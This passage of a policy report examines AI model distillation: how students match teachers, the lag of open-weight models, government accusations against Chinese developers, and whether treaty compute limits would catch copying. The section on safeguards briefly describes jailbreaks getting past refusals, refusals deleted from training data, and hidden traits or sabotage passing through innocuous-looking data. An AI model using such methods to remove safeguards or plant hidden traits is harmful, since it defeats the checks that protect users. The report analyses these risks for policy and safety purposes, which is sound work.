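Better methods can narrow the gap further. Ishmam and Marino (*Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, 2026) trained agents to use websites. In their method, a teacher model reads a student model's failed attempt, finds the first mistake and rewrites everything from there in the student's own style. The method needs only text from the teacher. Students trained on these corrections scored 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than students trained with other methods, including plain imitation.

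### Work the student did not train on

A student can fail on unfamiliar work in several ways. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) distinguishes harder problems in the same subject from tasks that combine skills the student learned separately. It also distinguishes a student that misses some of its teacher's gains from one that loses abilities its base model had.

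A student model seems able to learn from a teacher without losing its old abilities. During training, Kopiczko and colleagues mixed in some of the student's own earlier writing and penalised the student for drifting away from it. After AppWorld training with the open teacher, the smaller student scored 73.3 per cent on a mathematics competition, down from 74.7, and its scores for general knowledge and following instructions hardly changed.

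Distillation brings modest gains on new tasks. *ActionOPD* (2026) trained agents in two collections of simulated environments and tested them on four benchmarks left out of training, where their average scores rose by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points. In pre-training, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation improved predictions by up to 8.9 per cent on unfamiliar text and by at most 4.3 per cent on text like the training data. These results are more encouraging for a would-be copier than those of 2023, but they show only that students improved, which is much easier than matching the teacher on every task.

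Benchmark scores can also make a student look more capable than it is. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned teachers on the benchmark GPQA and then trained students on other text the teachers wrote. The students' GPQA scores rose too. A copy may therefore inherit its teacher's preparation for a particular test. An inspector checking whether a recipient has a near-equivalent model should use private tasks that neither model has seen.

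### Improving without the teacher

A distilled student can keep learning through practice, because distillation makes it good enough to solve some problems and learn from its successes. Its owner can also collect problems and tests from the teacher before losing access.

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on the base model. Early in its work on R1, DeepSeek tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, but their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully and their long answers became repetitive. It had more success with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion weights. The largest, trained without any example traces, became R1-Zero, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

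So a recipient with a large base model, enough chips and skilled engineers could probably keep improving a student after losing access. But those are most of what it would need to build a strong model without a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* calls distillation economical and effective, but says that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a similar warning from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained a Chinese model on OpenAI's answers. They said that too much distillation leaves a developer dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

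A direct test of independent improvement would be to cut a student's owner off from the teacher and measure the owner's progress over the next year or two. None of these experiments does that, so independent improvement has the weakest evidence of any part of near-equivalence.

### How far the best open models are behind

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of how far copies lag behind originals. The strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly come from Chinese companies that US authorities accuse of distilling American models. On an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. That gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the lag had been about three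 months.

Other measures give different lags:

- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60 on the same index, and GLM-5.2 scored 51.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.
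- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

How close Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appears to the leading US models depends heavily on the test. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* described it as performing near the frontier. A joint British and American government evaluation then found it far behind those models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That comparison is uncertain because CAISI, the American evaluator, based Kimi K3's cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

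These lags of roughly three to eight months reflect everything the companies did, including their own large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. MAGIC would forbid a run of that size. A recipient that obeyed the ban would start from a weaker model, and its copies would probably lag further behind.

### How much of the catching up is distillation

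A US official familiar with talks between the US and Chinese governments in July 2026 told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner told the Senate that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but that public information does not show how much this helps them. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason for their progress. She considers Chinese researchers innovative, and secrets also leak through break-ins and staff who change employers.

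Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, is less certain still. He points out that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, against millions for two other Chinese companies, but DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. This suggests that distilling Claude may have contributed little to DeepSeek's strength, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. Muennighoff and colleagues reached most of their teacher's AIME score with 1,000 examples. Anthropic could also count only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

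DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows that a company can produce strong reasoning without deliberately training on another model's traces. DeepSeek admits, though, that the web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned from those models indirectly. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a smaller mathematics model released in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought that model to 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for a version with ordinary post-training, so the method works without borrowed traces. A teacher can still improve the result, by 25.6 points on AIME in the comparison between the two models with 32 billion weights.

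The clearest evidence would come from training the same base model twice with the same amount of computation, once with the foreign outputs and once without them. Only the companies could do this at full scale. Without such a test, inspectors could examine training records to see what share of the data came from other models and at which stage of training the company used it.

Outsiders have weaker methods, such as watching whether the lag grows after American companies block accounts or stop showing their models' reasoning. If distillation is the main reason followers catch up quickly, the lag should grow within a release or two. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly since October 2025, but one month is too little to support a conclusion, and chip shortages would have the same effect.

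A model's strengths and weaknesses are another clue to whether the company relied on distillation. If it did, the model should do best on familiar benchmarks and worse on long or unusual tasks. The longer lag in cyber abilities fits this pattern, but the company may simply have given cyber tasks less attention.

Statistical tests can sometimes identify a student's teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) correctly linked six of seven models to R1 and raised no false alarms when R1 was not among the candidate teachers. In a broader experiment, its accuracy was 83 per cent for new students of known teachers and 61 per cent for teachers it had not been calibrated on. Such tests can detect distillation, but they can't measure how much of the student's ability came from it.

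On present evidence, distillation probably shortens the lag usefully for companies that already have strong base models, but the American officials who call it the main reason the lag is short have not published proof. If they are right, a monopoly developer could do much to preserve its exclusivity by protecting its outputs, but if the companies' own engineering matters more, the developer would have to rely mainly on the ban on rival training.

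### Safeguards and hidden traits

Distilled models pick up some of the original model's caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models produced less toxic text when trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline the same kinds of requests that ChatGPT does. But the recipient chooses the training data and can delete every refusal before training starts.

Other safeguards are separate from the model. A developer can filter requests and answers, keep logs and close accounts, but a student model trained on the outputs gets none of these protections. In DeepSeek's safety tests, R1 alone gave unsafe responses 85.9 per cent of the time when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Adding DeepSeek's risk-control filter reduced this to 4.3 per cent. Anyone who runs a copy on their own machines can leave out such a filter.

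The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploit development in the government tests. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the model came from distillation, so this result can't show that copying removed the safeguards. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them.

Student models can also acquire traits that nobody intended to pass on. Kopiczko and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model on harmful answers in one narrow area, with its reasoning switched off. The model then behaved badly in many other areas, even with its reasoning switched back on.

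A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's trait from training data that gives no hint of it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2025, gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers developed the same preference. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* also used number sequences and found that they could pass on some of a teacher's knowledge of a benchmark. The effect was weaker than with ordinary text, and teachers with no special knowledge of the benchmark sometimes produced small gains too.

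A recipient that reads through its training data for bias or sabotage could therefore miss it. In the owl experiments, however, the trait generally passed only between models that shared a base model. A state would be fairly safe from this effect if it distilled into its own base model, but more exposed if it started from one the monopoly developer had released.

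## What happened when AI companies trained on rivals' outputs

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $500 on OpenAI's API to generate 52,000 instructions with answers. They fine-tuned a small Meta model on them to create Alpaca, and published the data. Within weeks, researchers from several American universities released Vicuna, which they trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. They put the cost of training at around $300. Both groups restricted their models to non-commercial use. One reason the Stanford group gave was that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models.

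Gudibande and colleagues found that models of this kind mostly copied ChatGPT's style. These models didn't threaten any company's business, but the method was now public, and companies with much stronger base models could use it too.

### OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks published the evidence. OpenAI hid the reasoning traces of o1, its reasoning model at the time, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them as Muennighoff and colleagues collected Gemini's.

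A year later OpenAI complained again, in a memo sent to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report printed in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of using their outputs to train R1's successor. OpenAI had cracked down on customers who broke its terms, but distillation continued. OpenAI traced most of the activity to China and some to Russia. The report doesn't give the number of requests or accounts, so the scale is hard to judge from it.

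### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading against criteria, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
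| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools or operate a computer, programming, data analysis, and understanding of images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

The accounts averaged roughly 690 exchanges each. Some surely sent far more than others, but a programmer working with an AI agent could reach that average in a few weeks. Anthropic noticed the pattern across accounts, which together sent tens of thousands of similar requests about the same narrow skill.

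DeepSeek made few requests but chose them well. In some, it asked Claude to grade answers against criteria so that it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is close to the method that worked best for Hong and colleagues. In others, it gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out reasoning that might have led to it. DeepSeek could train on these explanations without seeing Claude's actual reasoning. It also asked for ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. A company can evidently use another developer's model to instil values in its own that the other developer does not share.

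Moonshot began with a broad set of skills and later concentrated on reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax's campaign is the most informative about timing, because Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. For a recipient this well prepared, the copying lag is almost entirely the time it takes to collect outputs, train on them and test the result.

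Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, using technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. Its post describes this evidence but does not include it. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. It says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models but gives no measurement to support this. Its counts of exchanges deserve more trust than this claim, since Anthropic can observe its own traffic but not its rivals' training.

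Many people had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that commentators pointed to complaints about Anthropic's own data collection, including a case over scraping Reddit, and recalled the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That history is relevant to whether Anthropic is entitled to complain, but not to whether the exchanges took place.

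### Attempts to copy Gemini

On the day of OpenAI's memo, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a wider group of copiers. Google had found frequent attempts by private companies and researchers all over the world to extract its Gemini models' abilities. During 2025 it saw no direct attacks on its leading models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Forethought's draft treaty splits up the encrypted weights to guard against theft by intrusion, but the attempts Google found used ordinary access to the models.

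In one campaign, Google counted more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the language of each question, across a wide variety of tasks. Google inferred that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces, but it does not say how useful the remaining answers were or name the sender.

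An honest recipient might send much the same questions, because a model that reasons well in a neglected language is also a benefit a monopoly developer would want to share.

### The American government's accusations

By April 2026 the White House had taken up the companies' complaint, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of industrial-scale campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Moonshot later released Kimi K3 and claimed that it performed competitively with Anthropic's Fable 5, which Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, called the most advanced model then widely available. In July, within a week of the release, the US government accused Moonshot of building K3 by covertly distilling an Anthropic model and of using Nvidia chips that US export rules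 forbid it to have, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). If both accusations are true, K3's performance cannot be attributed to distillation alone, because Moonshot also had more computing power than it was supposed to have.

The most detailed official account followed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The entry for Z.AI below also draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

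| Company | Student models | Teachers | Period | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal work, agents, writing |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics, material for reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Claude models, GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service, creation of images and characters |
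| MiniMax | M2 | Claude and Gemini models | Late 2025 | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude models, versions of GPT-5 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Programming, agents |
| Z.AI | Not specified | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | By mid-2026 | Reasoning |

The agencies add that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and improve the company's own software, so MiniMax was using the product in the ordinary way as well as copying it. A ministry or firm with access to a monopoly developer's models could easily do both, and cutting it off for copying would also end its legitimate use.

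### What the agencies say about cost and speed

The agencies say distillation significantly shortens these companies' development times and lowers their training costs. Some saving is plausible, since a company that buys worked examples doesn't have to produce them, but the advisory's summary gives no figure for either.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of about $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the sharpest line in the advisory. However, the figure was never a full account of costs. According to DeepSeek's own technical report, it covers chip rental for the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer no independent accounting in its place.

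A rough calculation suggests that access to Claude cost little. Suppose each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude produced 2,000 tokens of output, at $15 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's mid-range models in 2025. The total is $4,500. On the same assumptions, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges cost $390,000. The questions sent to Claude would add to these totals, and both companies probably used other teachers as well, but even ten times DeepSeek's total is under 1 per cent of $5.6 million. The large cost was developing the teachers, which the American companies paid for. If that is what the agencies mean by "true cost", they are describing how much distillation saves a copier, not a cost that DeepSeek hid.

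Their broadest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is weak evidence. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so tens of billions of tokens from a teacher model would be well under 1 per cent of that. A small share of the data can still matter a great deal in post-training, so volume is a poor measure of how much a company depends on distillation.

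SecureWorld also questions the agencies' statement that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies present this as an inference and give no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

### Do the dates fit?

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek couldn't have distilled a model that didn't exist yet, so the companies' release dates provide a simple check on the list.

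| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed models already available |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | 26 December 2024 and 20 January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | The above and Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | The above, two Gemini 2.5 previews, "GPT-4 Nano", and Claude Sonnet 4 (for six days) |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | The above, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (the last for two weeks) |
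| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | The above and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

"GPT-4 Nano", which is not an official name, presumably means GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. The twelfth model, "GPT-4 Mini", could be GPT-4o mini, released before R1, or GPT-4.1 mini, released after it.

At least nine of the twelve models therefore appeared too late to help train the original R1. The accusation can be true of them only if "R1 and V3" includes later revisions. GPT-5 could realistically have contributed to revisions from September 2025 onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, so V3.2 is the only one of these releases that could have used it. Collecting material that late would also conflict with the agencies' own dates, which put DeepSeek's collection between late 2024 and mid-2025.

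GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which certainly predate R1, are not reasoning models. DeepSeek's list omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for anyone building a reasoning model in late 2024. DeepSeek may still have used o1, and GPT-4o can write out useful reasoning steps when asked. But the list is weak evidence for the popular belief that R1 got its reasoning ability by copying an American reasoning model.

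MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as one of M2's teachers, but Google released it three weeks after M2 came out on 27 October 2025, so only a later version of M2 could have been trained on its outputs. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights under a permissive licence, so it is hard to call training on its outputs unauthorised. The release dates are consistent with Moonshot's main entries. GPT-4o was more than a year old when Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, and Fable 5 was already on sale when Moonshot released K3.

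These errors don't clear any of the six companies. Investigators may have found requests to all these models and then labeled them with the best-known product names. But the lists don't show how much a particular teacher model contributed to a particular student. An inspectorate enforcing a sharing treaty would need to record exact model versions and dates, because an accused state would quickly find mistakes like these by checking the dates.

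### What Chinese researchers published themselves

The most easily checked evidence comes from Chinese researchers' descriptions of their own work. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the training data.

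In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1. They translated the answers with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Anthropic attributes about 2,600 times as many exchanges to MiniMax. One person could collect 5,000 answers over a few weeks, and a developer that watched only for enormous volumes would not notice.

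Other projects had narrower aims:

- Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. They trained a smaller model to do the planning.

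A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it whenever it trains a model. This makes distillation valuable to a company that is short of chips. It also means that cutting off a recipient's access doesn't stop it from using the answers it has already stored.

Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, though the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models. Researchers who named their teacher models in a published paper presumably did not think they were admitting wrongdoing. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

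### China's reply

China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries both rejected the allegations in the September advisory, and the Commerce Ministry also defended distillation. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, from the state-run Global Times, add that the agencies provided no evidence.

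The complaint about evidence is partly fair, because the public cannot check the agencies' claims about who sent which requests. But Alibaba researchers wrote that they had trained Qwen models on the outputs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the accusation against the industry as a whole has some basis. The Commerce Ministry's defence is more serious, because it argues that the practice is not wrong and largely does not contest the facts.

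Chinese officials had taken much the same position in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, according to Reuters' sources, US officials warned that collecting outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. Both governments could therefore condemn theft while disagreeing about whether distillation counts as theft.

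The Commerce Ministry also accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly over computing power. That is an exaggeration today, since several American companies compete with one another and with Chinese ones. The same complaint would be accurate if a single international developer held a monopoly on advanced AI and forbade others to learn from its outputs, and the developer would then have to defend its monopoly.

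### American and European companies

American companies have trained on their rivals' outputs too. On 30 April 2026 Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found. According to TechRound, when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk first answered that AI companies generally distil one another, then said that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. He later called it standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". Validation could mean only comparing answers, but Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports the testimony as an admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

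The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* observes that Musk's testimony complicated a story that had previously been about foreign companies. It also complicated xAI's own position, because the company has been both a student and a teacher in distillation. Two weeks before Musk testified, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress that xAI was among the American companies accusing Chinese ones of distilling their models. The September advisory also lists xAI's Grok among the teacher models.

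According to The Decoder, Bloomberg's unnamed sources say Meta used Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to train a model code-named Avocado. This was probably authorised, because the owners of all three had published the weights under licences that allow a good deal of reuse. Meta has an enormous computing budget and apparently still found other developers' models worth training with, so a recipient with plenty of chips would not necessarily lose interest in distillation.

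The closest to a documented European case involves Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that hosts open models. In October 2023 it released Zephyr, a small model built on one from the French company Mistral. Hugging Face trained Zephyr on about 200,000 conversations that ChatGPT had generated, and then on GPT-4's ratings of answers to about 64,000 prompts. The paper on Zephyr has "distillation" in its title. In early 2025 Hugging Face also published a large collection of mathematical reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, whose licence expressly permits this.

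That last example gives some support to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's claim, which Chen and Li repeat, that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. However, most leading Chinese models come with published weights and permission to reuse them, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competitors. Companies in both countries distil, but the dispute is mainly about permission, and Chinese companies have more often distilled models without the permission they needed.

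### Treaty partners instead of rivals

These cases don't show what share of a monopoly developer's recipients would copy its models, because they include only companies that a developer detected, that published their methods, or whose owner had to testify in court. Nobody has counted the customers who had access and never trained on an output, and there may be millions of them.

The Chinese companies also had no lawful access to lose, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and a rule against distillation added little to the rules they were already breaking. A recipient of shared models, by contrast, would risk losing a service that its hospitals and schools used every day. That should deter some copying, but lawful access alone has not prevented it. Alpaca's developers were ordinary customers, and xAI was an American company with no national ban to get around.

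Commercial motives for copying would remain under a monopoly, though they would change. A health ministry has no chatbot to sell, but companies in its country might, and some of them would receive access too. A good copy of the monopoly developer's model might even be worth more than a copy is now, because it would compete only with the original, whereas Kimi K3 competes with several American models and many Chinese ones.

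A treaty could provide a shared statement of what the recipients may not do, which was missing in Chengdu. No such promise bound the companies in these cases, and their government never accepted that they had done anything wrong. A state that had agreed in writing not to distil would find it harder to call the practice normal afterwards. A promise not to steal intellectual property would not settle the disagreement over whether distillation is wrong.

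The ban on rival training would make an even larger difference, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were free to build their own large base models and train them on American models' outputs. The ban would also stop the distillation itself only if the fine-tuning runs exceeded the training threshold.

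## Whether limits on outside training would catch distillation

A training threshold limits how much computation a developer does itself. Distillation needs much less computation than training from scratch, so a rule that stops outsiders from building large new models may do little to stop them from copying an existing one.

### Three sets of thresholds

MAGIC would ban outside training above 10^24 FLOP, and Intelsat for AGI would require approval above 10^27. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, has proposed a third set of limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades. MIRI's plan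 would stop everyone from building stronger models, including the coalition, so there would be no new ones to copy. But its limits are the most detailed of the three, and a monopoly could adopt them.

| Plan | Oversight | Post-training | All training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Above a lower threshold, not yet set | No separate limit | Banned above 10^24 |
| Intelsat for AGI | Above 10^27 | No separate limit | Needs approval above 10^27 |
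| MIRI's draft | Above 10^22 | Banned above 10^23 | Banned above 10^24 |

Under MIRI's draft, anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop large modifications. Without this limit, someone could take a strong open model and use nearly another 10^24 FLOP to improve it. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. That includes distillation into an open-weight model,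 so MIRI's plan is the only one of the three with a limit designed for the stage at which most copying happens.

### How much compute a copy takes

In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives a common approximation for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Training on each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more per weight to work out how to adjust the weights.

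The table below shows hypothetical training runs in which each example has 5,000 tokens and the student trains on it once. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for its students, and 16 million is roughly the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. The times are based on MIRI's estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

| Student | Examples | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Under MIRI's draft |
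|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | 800,000 | 8 × 10^20 | 13 hours | Allowed, no monitoring |
| 32 billion weights | 16 million | 1.5 × 10^22 | 11 days | Monitored |
| 300 billion weights | 16 million | 1.4 × 10^23 | 15 weeks | Banned as post-training |

The training limits proposed in MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would allow all three runs. The largest run uses a seventh of the limit in MAGIC and about a seven-thousandth of the limit in Intelsat for AGI.

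Changing the assumptions doesn't make the treaty much more likely to catch distillation. Three passes over the 800,000 examples would take 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP. *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on post-training, lists OpenThoughts 3, a large public collection of reasoning examples, at about 10 billion tokens. Training the smaller student on all of it would take 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the student must also write its own attempts. Eight attempts at each of 800,000 problems, at 5,000 tokens per attempt, would bring the total to about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, still just below the level at which MIRI's monitoring starts.

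The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Many large models use only some of them. MAI-Thinking-1, for example, has a trillion weights but uses 35 billion per token (Microsoft AI, 2026). For such a model, P is roughly the number of weights used per token, so training it on the 16 million examples would take about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's rule would allow that run with monitoring, but would ban the same training for a dense student with only 300 billion weights.

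A recipient could also stay under the limit by splitting its training into several runs. MIRI's draft sets its post-training limit per run, so a treaty that adopts this limit should apply it to the combined total of successive runs on the same model.

### The base model, the chips and the staff

The fine-tuning takes little compute only because somebody has already trained the base model. One of the Commission's worked examples is a small model trained on 18 trillion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text would take about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4,500 times the compute in the table's first row.

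Both MAGIC and MIRI's draft would forbid that run. A recipient that stayed below 10^24 FLOP could train a base model of only about 9 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens, or a larger one on less text. The students that DeepSeek built on small base models were clearly weaker than those built on larger ones, so the limit is a real obstacle to making a good copy.

Under the threshold of 10^27 FLOP in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, the obstacle almost disappears. A model that used 35 billion weights per token, like Microsoft's, would have to train on nearly 5,000 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, more than 300 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Microsoft AI trained its model from scratch without distilling anyone else's, and reports that it scored 97.0 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A recipient with enough chips and skill could therefore build a strong model lawfully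 without copying, and distillation would only speed up the work.

Limits on chips restrict the use of a copy more than its creation. MIRI's draft would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 H100s for their 26-minute training run. A dense student with 300 billion weights would be harder to train in secret, because full training by the usual method needs nearly four times the memory of 16 H100s.

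Serving a copy to a whole country's hospitals would take far more chips. If those chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors could ask which models were running on them. Intelsat for AGI proposes a weaker form of this control by making the right to buy frontier chips one of the benefits of membership. A non-member could still use the chips it already had, or buy less advanced ones.

Finding skilled staff is a smaller obstacle to distillation. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their treaty would restrict, few enough for governments to keep track of. Distillation takes much less skill. University groups used it to make Alpaca and Vicuna, and a recipient could use the monopoly developer's own model to help write the training code.

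### Base models already in circulation

A recipient doesn't have to train a base model if it can download one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the Hugging Face website listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight family. If a monopoly were founded today, recipients would already have base models only a few months behind the best closed ones, even though a limit of 10^24 would make it illegal to train those models again.

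These base models would hardly limit a student at first, but they would over time, because a stronger teacher can't give an old base model more capacity. The student's general knowledge would also go out of date, and the recipient could update it only with facts it thought to ask about. The copying lag should therefore grow with each generation of the monopoly developer's models, although no experiment has measured how quickly.

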